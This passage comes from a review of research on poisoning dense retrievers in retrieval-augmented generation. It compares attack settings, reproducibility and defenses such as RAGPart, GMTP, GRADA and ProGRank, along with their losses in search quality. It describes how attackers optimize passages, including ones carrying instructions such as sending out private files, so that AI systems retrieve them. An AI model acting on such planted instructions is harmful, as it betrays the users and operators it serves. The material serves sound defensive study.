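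GTE's relatives are not immune, but these results don't contradict its 0 percent. Queries about one concept lie close together, so a few passages can cover many of them. aMPNet had a hit rate of 27 percent in the concept test and only 0.5 percent when the attacker used 100 passages against all kinds of queries. A retriever with Stella's score on concepts could well score close to zero against a broad attack. GTE's result is therefore plausible for an attacker who spreads 50 short passages over every topic, but it is almost no evidence about an attacker who picks one topic. GTE would probably do much worse against that attacker. Running the ideal simulation on GTE would be an easy way to learn more, because it needs only vectors and no search for text.

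### From differences between models to changes in one model

Someone who runs a retriever needs to know whether making it more robust would make it less accurate. Comparing retrievers that share an origin is a better way to find out than comparing ones that differ in size, training and scoring rule all at once. The two studies contain four pairs that share an origin, all with results on MS MARCO.

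Further training on MS MARCO raised Contriever's nDCG@10 from 20.6 to 40.7 and lowered its hit rate under GASLITE from 93.6 to 53.9 percent, improving both accuracy and robustness. The training that turned E5 into Arctic left nDCG@10 at 41.8 but nearly doubled the hit rate, from 9.5 to 18.6 percent. aMPNet and mMPNet share a base model, and mMPNet is one point more accurate but returns poison eleven times as often. This looks like a trade-off, but mMPNet also uses dot products and was trained differently. In the study by Li and colleagues, ReasonEmbed is both less accurate than Qwen3 and easier to poison, with an nDCG@10 of 32.3 against 43.7 and a hit rate@20 of 10.1 against 0.3 percent under HotFlip. Accuracy and robustness have no fixed relationship across these four pairs.

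The geometry of the vectors may explain why search quality and robustness to poisoning can vary separately. In some retrievers, the vectors of all texts point in roughly similar directions, so even two unrelated passages have a high cosine similarity. This crowding need not lower search quality as measured by nDCG, which depends only on the order of the passages. But it can place one poisoned vector close to many different queries at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif found crowding in E5 and much less in MiniLM, which is harder to poison. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between crowding and the poison hit rate on MS MARCO across the seven cosine retrievers in the 2026 study.

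They then tried to change this property in a single model by training the smallest Qwen3 with an added penalty for similar passage vectors. This cut the average similarity on FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 and left nDCG@10 at 35.5. The model did not become consistently more robust to misspelled, reordered and reworded queries, but they report no tests of it on poisoned passages. Whether spreading out the vectors protects against poison is still an open question, and it is worth testing because the change did not reduce accuracy on FiQA. They also changed the same model so that each token could draw on the text after it as well as before it, as in GTE. This brought no consistent gain either, though they note that such a change may need much more training than they gave it.

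Zhong and colleagues (2023) capped the length of Contriever's passage vectors without retraining the model. With the cap at 1.75, the poison hit rate@20 on Natural Questions fell from 99.4 to 0.6 percent, and top-20 accuracy on the clean corpus fell from 56.7 to 53.4 percent. They do not report a new attack designed for the capped model, so the 0.6 percent may understate its vulnerability. Still, the cap made Contriever more robust but less accurate, even though Contriever is the main reason that accuracy and robustness seem to go together in the comparison of eight retrievers.

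A retriever can be highly accurate without being easy to poison with broad attacks. On MS MARCO, GTE has the highest nDCG@10 of the eight retrievers, at 46.0, and a hit rate of zero. aMPNet is only two points less accurate than the best of the nine that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, and even their simulated attack rarely succeeds against it. To find out how much accuracy a particular retriever loses when it is made more robust, researchers have to measure that retriever before and after the change, using an attack adapted to the new version.

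## How much search quality do defenses give up?

Measured losses in search quality on clean collections range from almost nothing to two thirds of all successful searches. Some of this variation reflects real differences between defenses. The rest comes from the choice of retriever, collection and measure, and from tests so small that a few questions determine the result.

### Averaging over fragments

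RAGPart, one of the two defenses by Pathmanathan and colleagues, relies on the fact that a fragment of a passage usually has a vector close to that of the whole passage. RAGPart cuts every passage into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors of every possible group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, the number of groups is

C(5, 3) = 5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

Each passage then has ten vectors, stored in ten separate indexes. The retriever searches all ten indexes and returns the passages that appear in the most result lists.

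Suppose an attacker's text fills two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten three-fragment groups then contain some poison, but only three contain both poisoned fragments. If a single poisoned fragment is too diluted in its group to match the query, the poison gets only three of the ten votes and loses. A simpler method would join the text of each group's three fragments and compute one vector from it, but this would leave the poison at full strength in nine groups.

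Averaging also dilutes legitimate text. If one fragment of a passage about John Wilkes Booth mentions his hair and the other four cover his stage career, only the first helps with a question about his hair. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on FiQA against AdvRAGgen, an attack in which a specially trained language model rewrites an irrelevant passage until the retriever returns it for a chosen query. Averaged over four retrievers, the poison hit rate was about 90 percent without a defense, 65 percent with joined text and 9 percent with RAGPart. The success rate on clean data was 59 percent without a defense, 51 percent with joined text and 39 percent with RAGPart.

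RAGPart can also use a stricter intersection rule, which keeps only passages that appear in all ten lists. This removes more poisoned passages, but it also removes any relevant passage that is missing from even one list. If no passage appears in all ten, RAGPart fills the results with random picks from the lists. On FiQA, the intersection rule cut the average hit rate for AdvRAGgen from 9 to 3 percent and the success rate from 39 to 22 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues rejected the rule as impractical and used the majority vote for their main results.

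The number of fragments matters even more than the voting rule. In a series of tests on FiQA, the success rate started at 74 percent and the hit rate at 95 percent. With fragments in groups of three, using five fragments lowered the success rate to 60 percent and the hit rate to 14 percent, while using twenty lowered them to 26 and 9 percent. Short fragments have little context, so their vectors contain less information about the passage.

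The setting in this series with N = 5 and k = 5 averages all five fragments into a single group, so there is no vote. It kept the success rate at 60 percent and lowered the hit rate to 7 percent, half the rate for groups of three. It also needs one index instead of ten. This is one attack on one collection, but it suggests that the averaging stops the poison and the voting adds little.

### Masking the words that matter most

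RAGMask, the second defense, does not change the index. It retrieves more passages than it needs, hides m consecutive tokens at a time in each one, and recomputes the similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch of tokens lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, RAGMask removes that stretch from the passage. It then ranks the shortened passages again.

The rule works because a poisoned passage's rank often depends on a few words. This can also be true of a clean passage, when those few words answer the query. RAGMask cannot distinguish the two cases, so it will sometimes remove the words that made a clean passage relevant.

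The table gives success rates on clean data and hit rates for AdvRAGgen, all in percent. RAGPart uses five fragments in groups of three. GTE refers to GTE Large, an older model than the 7-billion-parameter GTE.

| Retriever and collection | Success, no defense | Success, RAGPart | Success, RAGMask | Hit rate, no defense | Hit rate, RAGPart | Hit rate, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 78 | 54 | 69 | 91 | 6 | 8 |
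| ANCE, Natural Questions | 55 | 18 | 35 | 79 | 3 | 8 |
| E5, Natural Questions | 94 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 7 | 4 |
| GTE, Natural Questions | 69 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 5 | 7 |
| Contriever, FiQA | 58 | 36 | 41 | 94 | 11 | 7 |
| ANCE, FiQA | 33 | 17 | 20 | 86 | 4 | 5 |
| E5, FiQA | 79 | 60 | 67 | 95 | 14 | 7 |
| GTE, FiQA | 64 | 43 | 47 | 83 | 6 | 5 |

Both defenses remove most of the poison, and RAGMask keeps more successful searches than RAGPart in all eight rows. On average, RAGPart loses a third of successful searches on each collection, while RAGMask loses 18 percent on Natural Questions and 25 percent on FiQA. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe both defenses as preserving utility, which understates these losses.

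With RAGPart, Contriever lost 31 percent of its successes on Natural Questions, about as much as GTE and a larger share than E5. This is a little surprising because Contriever was trained to treat random pieces of a document as equivalent to the whole, which is the property RAGPart needs.

RAGMask's loss of search quality depends heavily on δ. With δ = 0.01 and masks of ten tokens, the success rate on FiQA was 66 percent and the hit rate for AdvRAGgen was 7 percent. With δ = 0.05 and masks of 25 tokens, the rates were 71 and 9 percent. The second setting looks much better because it raises the success rate by five points and AdvRAGgen's hit rate by only two.

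How much search quality RAGMask gives up is less clear, because the undefended success rate is uncertain. It is listed as 74 percent for this series, which would make the loss three points. But the defended figures closely match those for E5, whose undefended rate in the main results is 79 percent, which would make the loss eight points. The results for δ = 0.5 are also odd. With that much tolerance, RAGMask should remove almost nothing, and the success rate does return to 74 percent. But the hit rate is 57 percent, compared with 95 percent without the defense, so the runs with and without the defense probably differed in some other way.

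### Deleting passages with improbable words

GMTP, the filter by Kim and colleagues, deletes whole passages. It uses the retriever's gradients to find up to ten tokens that contribute most to a passage's similarity to the query. It masks each one and uses BERT to estimate the probability of the original token there. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's score. If the score is below a tenth of the average for passages known to be relevant, GMTP deletes the passage and replaces it with the next one in the ranking.

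Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with two older filters. One deletes text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other deletes passages with unusually long vectors. The table shows nDCG@10 for Contriever on the clean corpora.

| Collection | No defense | GMTP | Perplexity filter | Length filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.452 | 0.494 | 0.425 |
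| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.602 | 0.383 |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.505 | 0.432 |

GMTP loses 7 percent of search quality on Natural Questions, 14 percent on HotpotQA and 25 percent on MS MARCO, while the perplexity filter loses at most 2 percent. All three filters removed almost every PoisonedRAG passage from the top ten, so the perplexity filter, which gives up the least search quality, is the best choice against that attack. GMTP's larger loss is justified when the poisoned passages are fluent. When a language model wrote them to sound natural, the perplexity filter removed only 2 percent of those that Contriever retrieved on MS MARCO, while GMTP removed all of them.

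The length filter's 37 percent loss on HotpotQA probably occurred because its cut-off was too close to the average length of ordinary passages. The cut-off for Contriever was 1.7, and Li and colleagues found that ordinary passages in ArguAna had an average length of 1.69. If HotpotQA's passages are similar, the filter would remove many of them.

GMTP's losses are hard to reconcile with its false-positive rate, the share of clean passages it removes. Kim and colleagues report a rate of 4 to 5 percent and take it as a sign that relevant information stays accessible. But most clean passages in a top-ten list are irrelevant, and deleting those cannot lower nDCG. If GMTP deleted relevant passages at the same rate as the rest, nDCG would fall by about 5 percent. On MS MARCO it fell by 25 percent, so GMTP must have deleted relevant passages several times as often as the rest. The false-positive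 rates may come from tests with DPR instead of Contriever, but that would not explain the gap, because DPR's nDCG also fell by a third, from 0.171 to 0.114, on MS MARCO queries containing the trigger word "iPhone".

A likely reason is that GMTP checks the tokens that tie a passage to the query. In a relevant passage, these often include a rare name or technical term, which BERT would have trouble predicting. Kim and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to average the scores of several tokens rather than rely on one or two. Relevant passages score slightly higher on average than other clean ones, which counts against this explanation, but the average could hide a group of relevant passages with very low scores.

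Some of the loss seems avoidable. When Kim and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with different training, DPR's clean nDCG@10 on those MS MARCO queries rose from 0.114 to 0.152. This recovered two thirds of the loss, and the filter still removed all the poison. The change made little difference on the other two collections.

Kim and colleagues also report that GMTP sometimes improves clean search. With DPR on Natural Questions, nDCG@10 rises from 0.418 to 0.478, but this gain probably comes from comparing scores on two different sets of queries. The undefended score is 0.418 for all three attacks, even though two of them add "iPhone" to every query and PoisonedRAG does not. On the queries containing "iPhone", DPR with GMTP scores 0.389, which is 7 percent below 0.418. Contriever's results don't have this problem, because its undefended score differs between the two sets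 of queries, as expected.

### Letting passages vote for each other

GRADA, by Zheng and colleagues, starts from a different weakness of poison. A poisoned passage imitates the query but often has little in common with the honest passages around it. GRADA takes the top ten passages, links each pair according to how similar they are, and lets scores flow along the links, as Google's PageRank does between web pages. Passages that resemble many others rise, and the top five go to the language model. The strongest version also subtracts a penalty for resembling the query:

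weight(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − α × (sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)), 0)

Here i and j are two passages, q is the query, and α is 0.4. The penalty weakens the links of poisoned passages that copy the question, but it also weakens those of legitimate passages that match the question closely.

HotpotQA is a poor fit for this method. One of its questions is whether Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue are both used for real estate. Answering it requires a passage about each building, but the ten candidates also include passages about other Manhattan towers. Those passages can get votes from one another without helping to answer the question.

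GRADA's clean results are exact-match scores, in percent. The table gives them without a defense and with the strongest version of GRADA.

| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.3 → 50.0 | 58.6 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7 → 51.0 | 58.7 → 62.0 | 65.0 → 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 → 43.3 | 50.0 → 54.7 | 55.0 → 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0 → 32.0 | 66.7 → 54.7 | 53.7 → 53.0 |
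| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 → 30.0 | 50.7 → 44.7 | 51.0 → 48.7 |

With GRADA, every model does much worse on HotpotQA, by 16 points on average, while scores on MS MARCO barely change. On Natural Questions, three models improve and two get worse, with changes ranging from +4.7 to −12.0 points. All five models used the same retriever and reranking, so these differences come from how each language model uses the passages. A test on Natural Questions could therefore make GRADA appear to improve search if it used only GPT, or to harm it if it used only Llama 70B.

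GRADA's gains also look smaller beside those of an ordinary reranker, which reorders candidates by relevance and isn't designed as a defense. Given the same ten candidates, BGE-reranker raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on Natural Questions from 58.6 to 64.7, while GRADA raised it to 62.0. Choosing five passages from ten can evidently help by itself. Switching from BGE-reranker to GRADA would lower the score by 2.7 points on Natural Questions and 18 points on HotpotQA.

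Zheng and colleagues also tested weaker versions of GRADA. On HotpotQA, each change that removed more poisoned passages also lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by about seven points. With passages linked by vector similarity and no penalty, the score was 64.0, almost the same as with no defense, but 84 percent of the PoisonedRAG passages stayed in the top five. Linking passages by shared words instead lowered the score to 57.3 and the share of poisoned passages that stayed to 64 percent. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 50.0 and the share to 19 percent.

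### Reranking by instability

ProGRank, by Yin and colleagues, tests how firmly a passage holds its place. It perturbs each pair of query and passage at random, for instance by hiding some of the passage's tokens, and repeats this 20 times in the main tests. Each time it computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters. If a poisoned passage depends on a few carefully chosen tokens, the gradient should change sharply whenever one of them is missing. The first of two penalties measures whether the gradients agree:

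consistency = |mean of the gradients| / √(mean of their squared lengths)

penalty = −log(consistency)

When all gradients are identical, the consistency is 1 and the first penalty is 0. If half of the runs give the same gradient and the other half give none, the consistency is 0.71 and the first penalty is 0.35. The second penalty measures how far the least stable runs are from the mean. ProGRank adds the two penalties, multiplies the sum by a weight between 0 and 1, and subtracts the result from the similarity.

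Nearly every candidate receives about half of its penalty, even though the weight is meant to limit the penalty to high-scoring passages and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. The weight is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1, applied to the difference between the passage's similarity and a reference value near the top of the ranking. Similarities here are cosines, so the difference is small. A passage 0.2 above the reference gets a weight of 0.55, and one 0.2 below it gets 0.45.

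Those penalties can be large. With the published settings, a passage whose less stable gradients differ from the mean by 10 percent gets a second penalty of 0.54, and one whose gradients differ by 20 percent gets 1.37. After halving, these penalties differ by about 0.4, while the cosine similarities of competing passages often differ by only a few hundredths. The penalties can therefore reorder clean passages for reasons unrelated to relevance. Yin and colleagues found that poisoned passages fell much further than clean ones, so the signal is informative, but even a small drop can push a relevant passage out of the top five.

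Their tests also include GRADA, GMTP and Kolhe and colleagues' RAGuard, a layered defense that repeatedly checks the retrieved set with one passage left out. (Another defense is also called RAGuard.) All four defenses use the same small candidate pools and language models. The attack figures are answer attack success rates, judged by a language model and averaged over three attacks. The clean scores are F1 on HotpotQA, exact match on Natural Questions and ROUGE-L on MS MARCO.

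| Defense | Attack success, HotpotQA | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, MS MARCO | Clean score, HotpotQA | Clean score, Natural Questions | Clean score, MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.756 | 0.891 | 0.440 | 0.175 | 0.235 | not given |
| ProGRank | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 4.73 |
| GRADA | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.251 | 0.90 |
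| GMTP | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 14.60 |
| RAGuard (Kolhe) | 0.377 | 0.307 | 0.385 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.235 | 118.17 |

By this measure, ProGRank stops every attack. Its clean score falls by 31 percent on HotpotQA and 14 percent on MS MARCO but rises by 29 percent on Natural Questions. Yin and colleagues claim a "favorable robustness–utility trade-off" in their abstract but call it "dataset-dependent" when they discuss these scores, and the second description fits better. Kolhe's RAGuard barely changes clean answers, but it lets through about a third of the attacks and takes 25 times as long as ProGRank.

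ProGRank's gain on Natural Questions, from 0.175 ± 0.035 undefended to 0.225 ± 0.106, is probably noise. Yin and colleagues used 80 questions per collection for these tests, so a difference of 0.05 amounts to four questions. Two runs would produce exactly these figures if the undefended system scored 0.15 and 0.20 and ProGRank scored 0.15 and 0.30. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, the whole gain comes from one run. The loss on MS MARCO is no more certain, at 0.033 with a spread of 0.101. Only the loss on HotpotQA, from 0.440 ± 0.026 to 0.304 ± 0.009, is clearly larger than the spread.

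Rival defenses seem to lose more search quality in the comparison by Yin and colleagues than in their own papers. On Natural Questions without an attack, GMTP loses 43 percent of its correct answers in this comparison, but only 6 percent with Contriever in the tests by Kim and colleagues. On HotpotQA, GRADA loses 43 percent of its F1 in this comparison, and between 16 and 47 percent of its exact matches in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, depending on the language model. Yin and colleagues warn that their shared setup may produce different numbers from the original papers. A shared test makes defenses easier to compare, but its designers have usually tuned only one of the defenses for it.

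### Retraining the retriever

Adversarial training changes the retriever itself. The trainer generates poisoned passages and uses them as negative examples, which teaches the encoder to place them far from the queries they imitate. Search then runs at its normal speed, with no extra check on each query.

The main obstacle to fine-tuning retrievers on poisoned passages has been the time it takes to make enough of them. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) present an attack that takes about two minutes per passage, roughly a quarter of the time HotFlip needs. They used it to make 7,000 poisoned passages from MS MARCO training examples and fine-tuned SimLM, a BERT-style retriever, on them. The attack's success rate then fell by an average of 7.9 percent, and nDCG@10 rose by an average of 0.002 over six test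 sets.

This result shows no loss of search quality, but very little protection either. The 7.9 percent is a relative reduction in attack success. On FiQA, where the attack had succeeded for 76 percent of the rankings, a reduction of that size would leave 70 percent. The definition of success is also unusual, because the poisoned passage only has to rank above the lowest-ranked relevant one. That is easy on the TREC query sets, which have dozens of relevant passages per query, and a poisoned passage can do so without reaching the top ten.

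Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give only the averages. An average change of 0.002 could hide a loss of several points on one test set and gains on others. The fine-tuning also gave SimLM 7,000 additional rounds of training on ordinary queries and relevant passages, which might have improved search by itself and hidden any harm from the poisoned examples. Comparing it with a second model, fine-tuned on the same pairs without the poison, would show whether this happened. Stronger training might increase both the protection and the loss in search quality, but this experiment doesn't show how fast either would grow.

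### Are the losses small enough to accept?

There is a good case that these losses are acceptable. On Natural Questions, GMTP lowers Contriever's search quality only a little and raises the number of correct answers under attack about sixfold. GRADA lowers the two GPT models' accuracy by almost nothing on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Chatbot users see the answers, not the ranking, and a language model can often still answer correctly when the ranking is worse. On HotpotQA, GMTP lowered nDCG by 14 percent, but the share of correct answers without an attack rose slightly, from 42.0 to 44.5 percent. Missing relevance labels may also make some of the losses look larger than they are.

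Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. A defense improves the average result only if the gain on attacked queries outweighs the loss on all the others. The break-even share of attacked queries is

break-even share = clean loss / (clean loss + gain under attack)

With Contriever on Natural Questions, GMTP lowers nDCG@10 by 0.036 when there is no attack and raises it by 0.249 under the PoisonedRAG attack. It therefore breaks even when attackers target 13 percent of queries. The break-even share is 24 percent on HotpotQA and 44 percent on MS MARCO. Few operators can expect attackers to target such large shares of their queries.

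This calculation understates the defense's value, because nDCG treats a poisoned passage like any other irrelevant one. If quality is measured by correct answers instead, the break-even share falls to 7 percent on Natural Questions and 26 percent on MS MARCO. It falls further if a planted false answer does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it surely does in medicine or finance. An operator who considers one planted answer as bad as fifty ordinary mistakes should accept a much larger loss of search quality in the absence of an attack than one who runs a recipe search.

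The measures used may understate the damage to search quality. Pathmanathan and colleagues measure clean search only by the success rate, which counts a query as successful if at least one relevant passage is retrieved, whatever its rank. They also did not test HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages and GMTP, GRADA and ProGRank all had substantial losses. The losses they report are already among the largest, and might well be larger if measured by nDCG.

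Tests of final answers can also miss damage when they use few questions. Zheng and colleagues used 100 per collection. If GRADA turned ten correct answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into correct ones, the score would fall by five points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time. A test of this size can detect the losses on HotpotQA, but it cannot show that a defense does no harm on Natural Questions or MS MARCO, where a loss of three or four points would look much like the small changes that Zheng and colleagues found.

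## How do attack settings differ between papers, and how much does that matter?

The attackers in these tests differ in their goals, knowledge and resources. These differences can change the same retriever's poison hit rate from near zero to near 100 percent, so a low rate may be due more to the attack than to the retriever or its defense.

Two studies widen the range of settings. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) covers attackers who plant instructions for a language model to obey, such as an order to send out private files. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 published attacks in the same setup. The table compares both with four other papers.

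| Paper | Attacker's goal | Access to the retriever | Query known? | Poisoned passages | Tokens the attack chooses | Steps | k | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box version | False answer | None | Yes | 5 per query | Copies the question | None | 5 | 100 per collection |
| Li and colleagues, HotFlip reproduction | Appear in results | Weights | Only a sample of other queries | 1, 10 or 50 in total | 50 | 5,000 | 20 | 3,452 on Natural Questions |
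| Li and colleagues, eight retrievers | Appear in results | Weights | Only a sample of other queries | 10 or 50 in total | 50 | Not stated | 20 | 3,452 to 7,405 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, HotFlip | Make an irrelevant document appear | Weights | Yes | 3 per query | Not stated | 30 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chang and colleagues | Deliver an instruction | Output vectors only | Yes | 1 per query | 10 by default | 30 | 5 | 100 per collection |
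| Zhang and colleagues | False answer or refusal | None or weights | Yes, for most attacks | Apparently 5 per query | Varies | Varies | 5 | 100 per type of attack |

All six use full collections. Yin and colleagues instead rank a pool of about 50 candidates, and Su and colleagues search samples of 10,000 passages.

### More passages, or a known query

Li and colleagues compared eight retrievers, changing only the number of passages. The table shows some of the poison hit rates@20, in percent.

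| Retriever and collection | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 49.0 | 89.3 |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Linq, HotpotQA | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| BGE-M3, Natural Questions | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| DIVER, Natural Questions | 10.6 | 20.7 |
| GTE, all three collections | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Raising the number of poisoned passages from 10 to 50 affects retrievers and datasets differently, so no fixed factor converts one result into the other. Contriever's rate rose by 40 points on MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA it was already near its maximum with 10 passages. Qwen3's rate grew about fourteenfold. The larger budget can also change which retriever looks safer. With 10 passages, DIVER was clearly easier to poison than BGE-M3 on Natural Questions, but with 50 the two were about equal.

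Knowing the query makes a much larger difference. Attacks that aimed 50 passages at unseen queries had hit rates between 0.3 and 11.0 percent on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Chang and colleagues attacked the same model on FiQA with one passage per known query, and the passage reached the top five every time. The collections differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of knowing the query. But Chang and colleagues used a shorter result list and had no access to the model's weights, which should both have made their attack harder.

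The attack was tested on 11 BEIR collections with an instruction that told the language model to answer "Yes" to everything. On its own, this text never reached the top five results. With five to ten well-chosen tokens in front of it, it reached the top five for nearly every query on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, typically requiring about 15 tokens for the attack to succeed on more than 80 percent of queries. Putting a copy of the query in front of the instruction, a common and much simpler method, worked for only about 20 percent of ArguAna queries.

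Collections tended to be harder to attack when the fifth-best clean passage, which the poison has to beat, was more similar to the query. Corpus size did not explain the difference. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Zhang and colleagues changed the competition from clean passages directly by expanding Natural Questions with passages that contain correct answers. The share of questions for which the black-box PoisonedRAG attack produced the false answer fell from 62 percent to 11 percent with a medium addition and 3 percent with a large one.

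Chang and colleagues call their queries natural because the user does not have to type a planted trigger word. The attacker still knows the query, although approximate knowledge seems to be enough. Rephrasing the queries reduced retrieval by less than 10 percent on most collections. In another test, AI agents often reworded the user's question before searching a real archive of company emails. The optimized emails still reached the top five at least 98 percent of the time, while emails containing a copy of the user's question did so as little as 56 percent of the time.

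At the other extreme, the attacker knows no queries. Li and colleagues tested this in their HotFlip reproduction by optimizing poison against corpus passages instead of queries. They added poison equal to 0.01 percent of the corpus, about six passages for FiQA and one for ArguAna. Even so, both versions of Contriever returned poison for more than 80 percent of test queries, while DPR and Dragon+ were barely affected. ArguAna is an easy case for this method because its queries are themselves arguments of about 193 words and look much like its passages. FiQA's queries are short questions, so its result is better evidence that an attacker can poison Contriever without knowing any queries.

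### What does an attacker gain from access?

Papers use "black-box" for quite different conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, a black-box attacker cannot even send text to the retriever. Chang and colleagues let the attacker submit any text and receive its vector, as a customer of a commercial embedding service can. Li and colleagues use direct transfer, which means they make poison with one retriever's weights and add it unchanged to a corpus that another retriever searches.

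Direct transfer failed almost completely in their tests. They tried every pairing of eight retrievers on three collections, with 50 passages each time, and no hit rate reached 1 percent. Even Contriever, which returned poison for 89 to 99 percent of queries when attacked through its own weights, almost never returned poison made for the others. The earlier reproduction found the same for seven older retrievers, with most rates at exactly zero.

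These results do not cover surrogate attacks, in which the attacker trains a model to imitate the target and then attacks the imitation. Li and colleagues left them out because training a good imitation of a large retriever takes a lot of resources, and a poor one would make the target look safer than it is. They consider surrogate attacks an open threat whose results could come much closer to those of white-box attacks.

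Transfer also works far better when the poison targets a single known query. Chang and colleagues tested how well such poison transfers between eight models on FiQA. Across the 56 pairs of different models, it reached the top five 61 percent of the time on average. Text optimized for OpenAI's model succeeded at least 60 percent of the time on every other model except Contriever, where it succeeded 20 percent of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that this test used only ten queries, so the figures for single pairs are rough. The average is still far above the 1 percent that Li and colleagues found.

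Pathmanathan and colleagues found something similar with AdvRAGgen, which they trained against Contriever. On Natural Questions, its hit rate was 91 percent against Contriever and still 70 to 81 percent against three other retrievers.

A plausible reason is that poison for one query can contain words related to the query's meaning, which every good retriever should respond to. Poison for thousands of unrelated queries has no common topic, so it has to rely on peculiarities of one model's vectors. If so, the failure of direct transfer is reassuring about broad attacks but provides little evidence about attacks on a particular query.

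Access to the weights may add almost nothing for that attacker. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG produced the false answer for 64 percent of Natural Questions queries with the retriever's weights and 62 percent without them. On HotpotQA, it did so for 79 percent with the weights and 81 percent without. Even without the weights, copying the question into the passage was enough to get the passage retrieved.

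Papers that attack the same retriever may score it differently. Li and colleagues score Contriever with dot products, as its designers intended, while Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues use cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules and found dot products easier to attack, especially when the attacker has the model's weights. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so attacks under it cannot exploit the long vectors that made Contriever so vulnerable in studies that used dot products.

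### How hard did the attack try?

A weakly optimized attack can make almost any retriever look robust. HotFlip compares a fixed number of candidate replacements at each step, so candidates multiplied by steps is a rough measure of effort. Li and colleagues used the original corpus poisoning attack's settings of 100 candidates and 5,000 steps, which allow up to 500,000 comparisons per passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues capped both at 30, which allows at most 900. They explain that they had many experiments to run and that stronger retrievers such as E5 and GTE Large needed more steps.

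They then repeated the attack on E5 with more steps, using fewer Natural Questions queries because making a single poisoned passage could take up to an hour. The table gives poison hit rates in percent. RAGPart uses five fragments in groups of three.

| Steps | No defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 | 78 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 88 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 2 |

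E5 therefore appeared resistant in the main results, with a hit rate of 18 percent, mostly because the attack runs were too short. GTE Large's 10 percent rate in the same results would probably also rise with longer runs, but the paper reports those only for E5.

The defenses worked well, with hit rates at 6 percent or below at every number of steps, including those left out of the table. The weak attack made them look less useful than they were. If E5's hit rate had started at 90 percent instead of 18, RAGPart would have lowered the hit rate against HotFlip by an average of about 62 points instead of 44.

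More steps also helped the broad version of HotFlip. In Li and colleagues' reproduction, its hit rate against Contriever-ms generally rose as the number of steps increased from 1,000 to 20,000, and the gain was much larger with one passage than with 50. Su and colleagues stopped at 3,000 steps, so if their attack is compared with a 5,000-step HotFlip, any difference in results could come from the number of steps as well as the method.

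Step counts are a poor way to compare different attack methods. Chang and colleagues used 30 steps, the same number as Pathmanathan and colleagues, but each of Chang's steps tested 5,000 candidate texts, for a total of 150,000. The attack cost $0.21 per target query with one of OpenAI's embedding models. At that price, there is little reason to assume a real attacker would stop early.

### What happens when someone repeats an attack?

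Results can differ even when two groups intend to use the same settings. Li and colleagues reran Zhong and colleagues' original code and also wrote a faster version, which cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The table shows the hit rates@20, in percent, for 50 passages on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Published in 2023 | Original code, run again | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
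| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The reproduction confirmed that a few dozen passages can poison a corpus of millions. Apart from Contriever-ms, the retrievers ranked in roughly the same order as before, but the attack success rate fell by more than half for one version of DPR and rose by nine points for ANCE because of a change meant only to save time. A ten-point gap between HotFlip results from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one retriever is more robust than another.

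Attacks with a single passage are even less stable. Against Contriever-ms, the faster version had an average hit rate of 44.6 percent over five runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points.

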